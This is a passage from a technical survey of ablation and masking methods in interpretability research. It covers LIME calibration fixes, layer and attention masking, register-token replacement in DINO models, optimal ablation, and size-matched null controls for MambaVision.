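An explanation computed with MCal describes the network and the map together. Adding the map changes the model less than retraining would, since the network still computes the same features. If the original classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, MCal can't make it recognise the dogs. But the corrected model gives different predictions for masked images, and LIME computes its explanation from those predictions.

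Sridhar and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on unmasked brain scans with MCal. They also applied LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to the brain-scan classifier with and without MCal. With MCal, the classifier's confidence fell less when only the highest-ranked patches remained, and also fell less when those patches were removed. They took the first result as a sign of better explanations and the second as a sign of a more robust classifier.

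However, MCal's loss favours the original prediction under any mask, so both falls could shrink even if the patches were ranked at random. The experiment didn't include a random ranking for comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better explanations.

ReCalX, a method from Decker and colleagues, divides the logits by a temperature that depends on how much of the image is altered. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and a temperature of 2 reduces this to 0.73. This can reduce excessive confidence in a masked prediction, but it leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it can't change "healthy" back to "tumour". In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations* (2025), the resulting explanations agreed better with human perception and with the locations of objects. In *Improving Perturbation-based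 Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), the method also made explanations more robust and improved their results in a retraining test.

### Layer masking in convolutional networks

Two other repairs act inside the network and need no fitting. Layer masking, by Balasubramanian and Feizi, passes a mask through a convolutional network alongside the image. The mask is 1 at visible positions and 0 at removed ones. Each convolutional or pooling layer works as follows:

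1. Set the removed positions to zero.
2. Fill a band just inside the removed region, at least as wide as the layer's filter. Each position gets the average of its visible neighbours, and the process repeats inwards until the band is wide enough.
3. Apply the layer's usual operation.
4. Update the mask, marking an output as visible if its filter window covered at least one visible input.

When a residual connection adds two branches, a position counts as visible only if it is visible in both. The layer near the end of the network that normally averages each feature over the whole image now averages over only the visible positions.

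No value from the removed region can affect the output, so layer masking passes the removal test that requires the same output for any two images identical outside the region. But some features still appear inside the region, because in the fourth step every window that touches a visible pixel produces a visible output. After ResNet-50's first two layers, a single 16-pixel square corresponds to 4 by 4 positions, and only one of these is still masked. The other 15 contain features computed partly from the padding, so later layers process a rough continuation of the surroundings.

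ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70 per cent when half of the 16-pixel squares in the image were removed at random. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve as squares are randomly removed, where higher is better.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| AlexNet | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| ResNet-50, training with grey areas | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
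| EfficientNet, training with grey areas | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

Layer masking helped the first three networks greatly. For the two that had seen grey areas in training, a plain grey fill worked better.

The order of removal gives stronger evidence that layer masking reduces the disturbance from the mask. With black squares, ResNet-50 did worse when squares were removed at random (0.181) than when the most salient were removed first (0.340). With layer masking, it did worse when the most salient squares were removed first (0.484, against 0.577 for random removal), as expected if the damage comes mainly from lost content.

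Most of the improvement depends on the padding. The accuracy score, averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal, was 0.388 with black, 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking. When the padding used zeros instead of the average of neighbouring values, layer masking scored 0.450, barely better than grey. Partial convolution, an earlier technique from inpainting, scales up the outputs at the border to compensate for the missing pixels. It scored only 0.192 with random squares, because the scaling strengthens the false edges.

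Layer masking also produced better explanations than grey squares in the LIME test described earlier, which covers the 20 highest-scoring squares with grey. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 33 per cent with layer masking's explanations but only to 61 per cent with those made using grey squares, even though the test itself used grey.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether a mask's shape reveals the object it hides, as a sunglasses-shaped mask might. They covered the object exactly, then cut the mask into four pieces and swapped these between opposite corners of the image. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the exact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, which they take to mean that it relies least on shape. The gap between the two is hard to interpret, because the rearranged mask leaves parts of the object visible, and a network that is less disrupted by masks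 will classify the object correctly more often. The low accuracy with the exact mask is more direct evidence that less information about the object remained.

### Attention masking in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, information from a patch reaches other tokens only through attention, so blocking attention to the patch's token is enough to remove it. Each attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens and applies softmax to turn the scores into weights. Covert, Kim and Lee remove a token by subtracting a very large number, before the softmax, from every score that points to it. Its weight becomes zero, and the weights of the visible tokens still add up to 1.

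The order of these steps matters. In the earlier example of four patches with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, setting the last two weights to zero after the softmax would leave a total of only 0.7, so the layer's output would be weaker than usual.

The block must also apply in every layer. The removed tokens stay in the sequence and each layer keeps updating them, so the other tokens could attend to them in any later layer without the block. The MLP processes each token separately, so it can't carry information between them. If the classifier uses the class token, the prediction is exactly the same as if the removed tokens had been dropped. Some transformers average all the patch tokens instead, in which case the average must leave out the removed ones. Keeping the tokens in place is convenient because every image in a batch then has the same number of them.

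Covert, Kim and Lee tested this on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets. They removed random patches from each image and measured the KL divergence between the masked and original predictions. This measure detects errors that cancel out in the class shares, but it also rises when the mask hides real evidence.

Most removal methods worked well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, the predictions of classifiers without fine-tuning moved steadily away from the originals, even with attention masking. After fine-tuning on masked images, attention masking and black patches performed about equally well, and better than every method without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models received no more of the image than the others, so lost content can't explain all of the change in the other models' predictions.

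This supports the medical results, where attention masking alone changed the bias only slightly. It also limits Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no masked training. Attention masking keeps the removed content out of the computation, but it doesn't prepare the network to work with fewer tokens.

Removing the masked tokens still reveals where the gap is, because the visible tokens keep their position information. Covert, Kim and Lee found signs of this when they ran a version of ROAR, which trains new classifiers on images masked according to different attribution maps. Their own maps scored worse than several others, although they had done best with the fine-tuned classifier. When they retrained without position information, their maps again caused the fastest drop in accuracy for small numbers of removed patches. The earlier retrained classifiers had probably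 been using the location of the gap to identify the object.

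## Zeroing and replacing register tokens in DINO models

Replacing a network's activations can disturb it much as covering parts of an image with grey squares does, and Parodi and colleagues measured this effect for the register tokens of DINO models. DINO models are vision transformers trained on unlabelled photographs, with one network learning to match another's outputs. Researchers use the trained network to extract general-purpose image features.

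### What registers are for

Some vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with exceptionally large vectors, mostly in areas with little content, such as sky or water. The network seems to store information about the whole image in these tokens, so they no longer describe their own patches well. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding registers, which are extra tokens that take part in attention but correspond to no patch, to give the network somewhere else to keep global information. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, a reproduction of their work, found tokens with unusually large vectors in a small model too.

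Parodi and colleagues studied DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which has four registers and an extra training objective that preserves the similarities between patches. When they set the registers to zero in the small version of DINOv3 (ViT-S, about 21 million parameters), its classification accuracy fell from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. In the last layer, the four registers receive 29.1 per cent of the class token's attention.

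Zeroing suggests that the network needs its registers, but their content may matter much less than that result implies. An earlier blog post by Parodi, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, reported that accuracy survived when average values replaced the registers, though it also called them "load-bearing" and advised people who use these models to include them in their features. The last layer's attention maps are not a reliable guide either, because according to *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), they do not faithfully show how large DINOv2 models with registers form their global features.

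### Four replacements and three tests

Parodi and colleagues compared four ways to overwrite the registers:

- **Zeros:** every entry of the register's vector becomes 0.
- **Means:** each register gets its average value at that layer, computed over 5,000 ImageNet images.
- **Noise:** each entry gets a random value from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that entry usually has.
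- **Shuffling:** each image gets the registers of another image in the same batch, with a new shuffle at every layer.

They overwrote the registers after every transformer block, starting from block 1. After a single replacement, the registers could have collected information from the patches again in the next attention step. Because they repeated it after every block, the other tokens read only the inserted values, so from then on the registers can't pass on anything about the image.

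The three main tests use frozen features, so the network's own weights stay fixed. For classification, a single linear layer learns to predict one of 1,000 ImageNet classes from the final class token, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For segmentation, another linear layer labels each patch token with one of 21 classes, such as "dog" or "background". The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them, and the final score is the average over all classes.

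The correspondence test needs no trained layer. It takes a patch from one version of a photograph and finds the most similar patch token in another version that is cropped and coloured differently. The match counts as correct if it is at most one patch from the true position.

### Only zeros do damage

The table gives the results for the small models, in per cent. "v2" is DINOv2 with registers and "v3" is DINOv3.

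| Registers | Classification, v2 | Classification, v3 | Correspondence, v2 | Correspondence, v3 | Segmentation, v2 | Segmentation, v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Means | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

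All four interventions remove the image's own information from the registers, but only zeroing seriously harms performance. The loss of that information therefore can't explain why zeroing lowers DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points.

The larger ViT-B models, with about 86 million parameters, behaved the same way. Zeroing the registers reduced classification accuracy from 73.3 to 36.8 per cent in DINOv3 and from 74.5 to 55.2 per cent in DINOv2. No other replacement changed any score by more than 0.8 points.

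Shuffling is the strictest of these tests because it gives the model registers with information about the wrong image, whereas an average register contains no information about any particular image. If later layers relied on that information, combining a photograph of a dog with registers from a photograph of a lorry should disrupt their processing. The noise results also show that the registers don't need the usual relationships between their entries, since Parodi and colleagues matched the mean and variance of each entry separately.

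The registers do contain image-specific information. In his blog post, Parodi trained linear classifiers on single registers and reached 50.1 per cent accuracy from one of DINOv3's four, and 61 to 64 per cent from each of three of DINOv2's. A linear classifier can therefore extract the class from a register even though the model's own features don't depend on it. Neither a high score from such a classifier nor a large drop under zeroing proves that the model uses a component.

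In the blog post, Parodi also zeroed the registers one at a time. In DINOv3, the four separate drops in classification accuracy added up to 7.0 points, while zeroing all four at once lowered accuracy by 36.6 points. Parodi took this as a sign that the registers work as a coordinated system. A more likely explanation is that the disturbance from each zeroed register adds to the others. Redundancy could also produce this pattern, as with the two dogs in one photograph, but if the registers were redundant, replacing all four with their means should have hurt accuracy as well.

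### How much each replacement disturbs the network

The network's performance might have survived the replacements because they left its internal state almost unchanged. To check this, Parodi and colleagues compared each patch's final features with and without the intervention. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In DINOv2, the similarity was 0.605 with zeros and between 0.952 and 0.959 with the other replacements. In DINOv3, it was 0.584 with zeros and 0.998 or 0.999 with the others.

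They conclude that the replacements genuinely alter the features. This is convincing for DINOv2, but 0.998 indicates a very small change. In DINOv3, the image-specific part of the registers hardly reaches the patches. This fits the conclusion that the model doesn't use that part, but it also makes the replacement test less demanding.

They also compared attention patterns by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two patterns and uses KL divergence to measure how far each one is from that average. Identical patterns score 0. In the last layer, the divergence was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with means in DINOv3, and 0.144 and 0.005 in DINOv2. With zeros, the divergence was 0 in the first layer, where the input is still the same, and grew through the network, as expected if each layer passes a distorted input to the next.

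These figures show that zeroing causes a much larger disturbance, but they do not show whether the damage comes from the disturbance's size or its unfamiliar direction. Size-matched controls, like those of Kousar and Zia, are designed to separate the two.

Parodi and colleagues also zeroed four random patch tokens to test whether a vision transformer collapses whenever four of its tokens are zero. This lowered classification accuracy by at most about 1 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the larger ones, so the models are unusually sensitive to zeroing registers. The control doesn't explain why, because four patches out of roughly 200 also receive much less attention than registers and have neighbours with similar content.

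### The class token as a control

To check that mean replacement can do harm, Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token with its average. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Mean replacement can therefore expose a dependence on image-specific content, so the lack of harm when the registers are replaced is evidence that the model does not depend on such content in them.

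However, the design guarantees this result, because a linear classifier that reads the class token must give every image the same label if that token is the same for every image. The control confirms that the procedure deletes what it should, but it doesn't show that mean replacement would detect a weaker, indirect dependence. The registers could affect the test results only indirectly, since none of the three tests uses them as input.

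Segmentation and correspondence would allow a harder test, because they use the patch tokens and can depend on the class token only through attention. In DINOv2 without registers, zeroing the class token reduced the segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 per cent. With registers, the score fell only from 71.3 to 70.7 per cent. Parodi and colleagues infer that registers keep the patch features from depending on the class token. But this comparison relies on zeroing, so their own objection applies to it. The model without registers may need only a plausible class token, not the one computed from the same image. Measuring segmentation with class tokens inserted from other images would show whether this is the case.

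The conclusion about registers is also limited to frozen features. With fine-tuning, the network could learn to use register content that it now ignores. Parodi and colleagues say this content might be necessary for image generation and for few-shot adaptation, where a model learns a new task from a handful of examples. They also point out that replacing the registers in a single layer could reveal dependencies that their all-layer intervention misses.

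### Massive activations

Parodi and colleagues write that nobody had applied such replacement controls to register tokens, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already tried one in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fixed all registers of DINOv2 at their averages in every layer. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent in ViT-S and from 84.8 to 85.0 per cent in ViT-B, and stayed at 87.0 per cent in the much larger ViT-G.

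They did the same with masked autoencoders fine-tuned for classification, which have one extra token that works as a register. Accuracy didn't change at any of three model sizes. This extends the result beyond frozen features and suggests that ordinary fine-tuning for classification doesn't necessarily make a model depend on its register's content.

Sun and colleagues came to registers after discovering that a handful of activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 while the median was 0.2, and at most four of roughly 40,000 activations were unusually large in this way. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they typically occur at the first word, at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

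These activations barely vary with the input. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Zeroing it changes its value about 18 times as much as mean ablation does, by the distance formulas given earlier. Sun and colleagues tried both replacements, and ran a similar test on the two largest activations in CLIP's ViT-L, a vision transformer.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
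|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, five language tests | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, five language tests | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |
| CLIP ViT-L, ImageNet | 75.5% | 59.8% | 75.5% |

Zeroing the same number of average-sized activations in the language models had no effect. The network evidently depends on the massive activations, but only as constants. They act as a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds regardless of the input.

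Normalisation is part of the reason. Before each attention step, the network divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size. Suppose a vector has 100 entries, one of them 1,000 and the others 1. Its root-mean-square size is about 100, so after division the large entry is about 10 and the others are about 0.01. Setting the large entry to zero reduces the root-mean-square size to about 1, so the other 99 entries come out at about 1, a hundred times larger than before.

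Tokens with massive activations also receive most of the attention in later layers, and they make nearly the same contribution to every token that attends to them. Removing the massive activations removes this constant contribution and shifts attention to other tokens.

In DINOv2's ViT-G with registers, the massive activations occur in only one register, which also receives most of the class token's attention in the last layer. Zeroing that register would remove them. Losing them may only partly explain Parodi and colleagues' results, because Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the small DINOv2 model without registers, and the small models with registers may not have them either.

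### When zero works as well as the mean

Zeroing isn't always this misleading. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared ways to replace individual neuron activations in the attention layers of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They introduced peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and inserts the midpoint of the fullest bin, roughly the neuron's most common value. In the earlier example with outputs of 0, 0 and 15, it inserts a value close to 0 instead of the mean of 5.

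They replaced a randomly chosen half of these neurons and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 80.3 per cent to 48.7 with either zeros or means, and to 47.7 with peaks. These differences are well within the variation between random selections of neurons. The order was clearer in the language model Mistral 7B, though the gaps were still small: 51.3 per cent with peaks, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros.

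This is probably because most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak are nearly equal. Registers and massive activations, however, have means far from zero. A researcher can check this before an experiment by comparing a component's mean with its standard deviation. The larger the mean is relative to the standard deviation, the more the two methods differ.

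The three methods use nearly identical replacements, which would disrupt later layers in nearly the same way. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that the drop of about 32 points in ViT-B/16 comes from lost information. Pochinkov and colleagues also tested a form of resampling, which gave a lower accuracy of 39.3 per cent, but they took the activations from images of random pixels. Those activations may be as unlike the network's usual ones as any constant, so the result is little evidence about resampling from real photographs.

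The effect of zeroing also depends on what is set to zero. An attention head, one of several parallel attention computations in a layer, adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing that output has the same effect as deleting the head. Zeroing a register overwrites the residual stream at that token, but the token stays in the sequence and other tokens can still attend to it. The network therefore still has four register tokens, now with abnormal values, which makes it different from a network without registers.

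*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation on attention heads in language models for this reason. It tests the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, which is the relevant test for pruning, where an engineer will delete the heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group's whole output, including the constant part. In its early experiments, mean ablation had often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also starts with zeros but calls them an arbitrary choice, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

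The number of components replaced also matters. *Through the Looking Glass* found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when they replaced only the parts of a transformer needed for a prediction. The much larger gap mentioned earlier appeared when they replaced all the other parts instead.

### Optimal ablation

The least harmful constant that Li and Janson searched for in GPT-2 small is the basis of a method they call optimal ablation. They define the constant by how much it changes the model's predictions, on average over the inputs of interest:

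`a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(f(x, a), f(x))`

Here f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The component with outputs of 0, 0 and 15 shows how this differs from the other methods. Suppose the later layers predict "cat" if its output is above 3 and "dog" otherwise. The normal predictions are then dog, dog and cat.

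| Replacement | Inserted value | Predictions that change, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 |
| Resample | 0 or 15 | 1.33 on average |
| Optimal | Any value up to 3 | 1 |

Without the component's information, the model has to treat all three images alike, so at least one prediction must change. Mean ablation changes a second prediction only because the model treats 5 as evidence for a cat.

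The example also shows why, as Li and Janson prove, no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Resampling inserts 0 two thirds of the time, which changes one prediction, and 15 one third of the time, which changes two. Its average damage is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The same argument applies to random noise.

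Optimal ablation, which searches for the best constant replacements, would add little for the registers. Replacing them with their means already left performance almost unchanged, and the best constants could do no more damage by the same measure. The method is more useful when every simple replacement does damage and a researcher wants to know how much of that damage is avoidable.

Li and Janson tested this on whole sets of components in GPT-2 small. They kept 1,000 connections that together perform the name-completion task and replaced the rest. With optimal constants, the remaining network's predictions were closer to the full model's, with a loss 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. A small part of the network could therefore account for the task much better than it appeared to under the other two methods.

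This improvement may occur just because the constants give the remaining components less misleading input, or because they tune the network to solve the task in a way it normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. The risk is probably greater when the search adjusts many constants at once than when it adjusts one.

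An optimal constant may also be a value that the component never produces. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, includes optimal ablation as a baseline but uses activation patching for its main evaluations. It cites several studies that prefer activation patching because it inserts only values that a component would take on some input.

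However, Li and Janson point out that replacing an activation with almost any value, even a real one, creates an unfamiliar combination of activations, because the layer's other components nearly determine the one replaced. A real value can also cause errors in later layers. In the three-image example, inserting 15 makes the model classify both dogs as cats.

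## Separating the loss of a block's content from the size of the disturbance

A drop in accuracy after mean ablation may reflect the loss of what a block computed, or only how sensitive the residual stream is to any change at that point. Kousar and Zia tried to separate the two explanations by making other changes of the same size in the same place.

Their main subject is the image classifier from Hatamizadeh and Kautz's *MambaVision* (2024). It has two convolutional stages, then two stages that each contain Mamba mixers followed by attention layers. A Mamba mixer reads the tokens in order and keeps a running memory, and the image influences what the mixer stores and reads out.

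Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B) and two controls without Mamba mixers. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer with 12 attention layers that all work on the same grid of patches. Swin-T also has 12 attention layers, but its grid gets coarser from stage to stage, as MambaVision's does. Here, a block is one Mamba mixer or one attention layer. The MLPs and the convolutional stages stayed intact throughout.

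### Shuffled channels and flipped signs

At each token, a block outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. Mean ablation adds this vector to the residual stream:

`D = average output - actual output`

A null is a control that lacks the property under test, here the relation between the added vector and what the block computed. The size-matched null also adds the numbers in D, but shuffles them so that each lands in the wrong channel. A second null keeps each number in its channel but gives it a random sign.

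Suppose a block has four channels, its output for one token is (6, 1, 1, 2), and its average output is (2, 3, 3, 1).

| Intervention | Vector added | Block's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | −4, 2, 2, −1 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |
| Shuffled null | 2, −1, −4, 2 | 8, 0, −3, 4 |
| Sign-flip null | −4, −2, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 3, 3 |

All three added vectors have a size of √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. Mean ablation replaces the block's output with its average, which is the same for every image. The shuffled null leaves the block's real output in the stream and adds a disturbance. The sign-flip null inserts the average in the first and third channels, where the sign stays the same, just as mean ablation does. In the other two channels, it doubles the output's distance from the average.

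Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all images and tokens, then repeated the test with ten different shuffles and averaged the results. With one shuffle, mean ablation of Swin-T's first block appeared 1.65 points worse than the null, but the average difference over ten shuffles was only 0.32 points.

### Content effect and content share

The content effect of a block is the difference in accuracy between the two interventions, in percentage points:

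`C = accuracy under the null - accuracy under mean ablation`

In the second layer of DeiT-Small, for example, mean ablation caused a drop of 9.66 points and the shuffled null caused a drop of 5.44, so C is 4.22. C is positive when removing the block's output does more harm than an equally large disturbance, and negative when it does less.

A block that costs only 0.1 points when removed can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, so Kousar and Zia also scale the content effects by the damage. With d as the accuracy lost under mean ablation, the content share of a model is:

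`R = sqrt((C1^2 + C2^2 + ...) / (d1^2 + d2^2 + ...))`

They subtract an estimate of the sampling noise from each squared C, since noise would otherwise inflate the result. Suppose that removing two blocks lowers the score by 3 and 4 points, and that their nulls lower it by 2 and 6. The content effects are +1 and −2, so their average is −0.5 and the content share is √(5/25) = 0.45. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but a block whose null was too harsh then raises the share as much as one whose content mattered.

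### Results on 50,000 photographs

Kousar and Zia ran every test on the whole ImageNet validation set. The pooled effect in the table is the average over a model's blocks. The last column gives the content share calculated from the rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes instead of from accuracy.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Pooled content effect (points) | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
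|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In MambaVision-T, shuffled disturbances did about as much damage as mean ablation. The 90 per cent interval for the pooled effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin of ±0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs. The 12 blocks also ranked similarly under the two interventions, with a correlation of 0.83. After correction for multiple tests, only the last attention layer had a significant content effect, of 0.19 points.

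MambaVision's small pooled effect is weak evidence on its own that content doesn't matter. Swin-T's pooled effect is also small, but only because two blocks with significant negative effects partly cancel six with significant positive ones. MambaVision's effect also stays within a fixed margin more easily because removing any one of its blocks does so little damage. Relative to that damage, content accounts for about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. The interval for MambaVision-B runs from 0 to 0.46, so its figure could be entirely noise.

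The damage depended heavily on where the disturbance entered. A disturbance about a fifth the size of the residual stream caused a loss of 0.58 points at one attention layer and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer. Shuffled vectors rank the blocks in much the same order as ablation does, so the ablation ranking alone doesn't establish that attention matters more than Mamba. The attention layers always come after the Mamba mixers in their stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layer type from that of position.

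The choice of metric can reverse the result for a single block. When Kousar and Zia removed the last attention layer, accuracy fell by 0.23 points, against 0.04 under the null, but the null lowered the log-probability of the correct class more. The rank of the correct class hardly differed between the two, so they attribute the disagreement to confidence, which an intervention can lower without changing the order of the classes.

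The near-equality did not hold for every kind of image. When Kousar and Zia reduced the contrast of 10,000 photographs, no block had a significant content effect, but with JPEG compression, Gaussian noise or blur, four or five of the 12 blocks did. Under noise, the effect was 4.07 points for the first Mamba mixer, up from 0.08 on clean images, and −4.02 for the first attention layer in the same stage. The replacement averages still came from clean images, which may have contributed to both figures, but a block that seems dispensable on clean photographs may be important on noisy ones.

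### When the null is stranger than the ablation

Removing the first layer of DeiT-Small lowered the score by 1.4 points, while the shuffled null lowered it by 10.1. The lost content can't explain this gap, because the null leaves the layer's real output in place. Shuffling can put large values in a channel that normally carries only small ones, and later layers may handle that badly. In that case the null is itself out of distribution, as a photograph with a grey square over part of it is.

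Excluding this layer from the calculation also lowers DeiT-Small's content share from 0.91 to about 0.46, based on the published per-layer figures. Swin-T's low share depends on a single block too. Its first block has a content effect of only 0.32 points, but removing it causes a 6.65-point drop, which enlarges the share's denominator. With that block excluded, the share rises from 0.24 to about 0.43. One layer in each model therefore accounts for most of the large gap between the two controls. The DeiT-Small results still show that the test can detect content, since mean ablation was worse than the null by 4.2, 2.4 and 1.3 points in the second, third and fourth layers.

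An overly harsh null could also have hidden real content effects in MambaVision. Kousar and Zia address this with the sign-flip null, which never moves a large number into a quiet channel. In MambaVision-T, ranking the blocks by damage gave nearly the same order as with shuffling (a correlation of 0.91), and the pooled content effect was −0.005 points instead of −0.016. So misplaced large values don't explain the result for MambaVision-T. But the sign-flip null matches mean ablation in about half of the channels, which makes it harder for the two to differ.

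Experiments on language models show how much a result can depend on the choice of null. Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and their small reconstruction errors had been found to change GPT-2's predictions far more than random vectors of the same size did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) re-examined this finding. The original random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, unlike real activations. When the random vectors were given the same correlations between channels as real activations, most of the difference disappeared, though the match varied from layer to layer.

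A network can also be more sensitive to meaningful directions than to arbitrary ones. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found directions for concepts such as gender by comparing activations on matched sentences ("He ran home" and "She ran home"). In six language models, pushing an activation along one of these directions changed later layers more readily than an equally large push along a mixture of two. There was no such difference when the directions were random.

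A positive content effect could therefore mean that losing the block's information harmed the network's performance, or that mean ablation happened to push the stream in a sensitive direction. Kousar and Zia accept this, and define C as the part of the damage that depends on direction once size and place are fixed. Conversely, if the real vector points in an unusually harmless direction, as it may in DeiT-Small's first layer, that can offset the damage from the lost content and bring C close to zero. Such a coincidence is unlikely across all of MambaVision-T's blocks and both nulls, but it is a real possibility for a single block.

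Matching the size also removes an effect that may be due to the content. A block whose output varies strongly from image to image has a large D, and therefore an equally large null. In MambaVision-T, the most damaging block to remove was also the one with the largest disturbance relative to the stream. The null shows that a vector of that size is harmful there, but the size itself results from what the block writes to the stream.

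### Resampled activations don't remove the problem

*Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of neural networks, recommends resample ablation over replacing activations with zeros or means, because an out-of-distribution value could make performance look better or worse than it should. If unnatural averages caused most of the damage in MambaVision, resampling should do less damage.

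Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with the same block's output on a randomly chosen image, using three draws per block. Resampling ranked the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. It did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven blocks and significantly less for none, and the average drop was 0.18 points larger.

They attribute the extra damage to size, since resampling moves an activation about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation does. The inserted output also carries information about the wrong image, and the experiment can't separate these causes because the resampled vectors were not matched in size. It does show that the ranking of blocks isn't a side effect of using averages. But replacing a block's output with a realistic value still removes the block's information and disturbs the stream at the same time, so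 resampling alone can't show how much damage each causes.

Shuffling the registers in DINO models showed that resampling is not always harmful. A real activation also does less damage if it comes from a similar input. For the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson also took replacements from the same sentence with different names. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 88.9 per cent as much damage as this replacement and 17.7 per cent as much as ordinary resampling. Keeping the rest of the sentence the same probably avoids most conflicts with the other activations, but it also preserves some of the component's information, so it tests only what the names contribute. An image version would need pairs of photographs that differ in one object.

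### Removing all blocks of one type

If each block contributed separately, removing several together would do about as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. Kousar and Zia removed all of a model's Mamba mixers together, and then all its attention layers. The last column of the table shows the damage when every block in the group received a shuffled disturbance instead of being removed.

| Model and group | Sum of single drops (points) | Drop when removed together | Ratio | Drop under the group null |
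|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 |
| MambaVision-T, attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 |
| MambaVision-S, Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.0 | 1.54 |
| MambaVision-S, attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.2 | 3.82 |
| MambaVision-B, Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| MambaVision-B, attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.4 | 1.10 |

Some of this growth would happen with any disturbance. A classifier changes its answer only when another class scores higher than the correct one, so two disturbances that are each too small to change the answer may change it together. The group nulls show milder growth, with damage 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single effects.

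For a fair comparison, the group null must also preserve how the vectors from different blocks line up. Two vectors of size 1 add up to size 2 if they point the same way, but only to 1.41 if they are at right angles. Giving each block its own shuffle destroys any alignment, so Kousar and Zia used one shuffle for all blocks of a stage, and the table shows those results. With separate shuffles, the attention group of MambaVision-T lost 4.22 points instead of 7.81, so alignment accounts for part of the loss. The real group ablation still lost 12.77 points more than the null with the shared shuffle.

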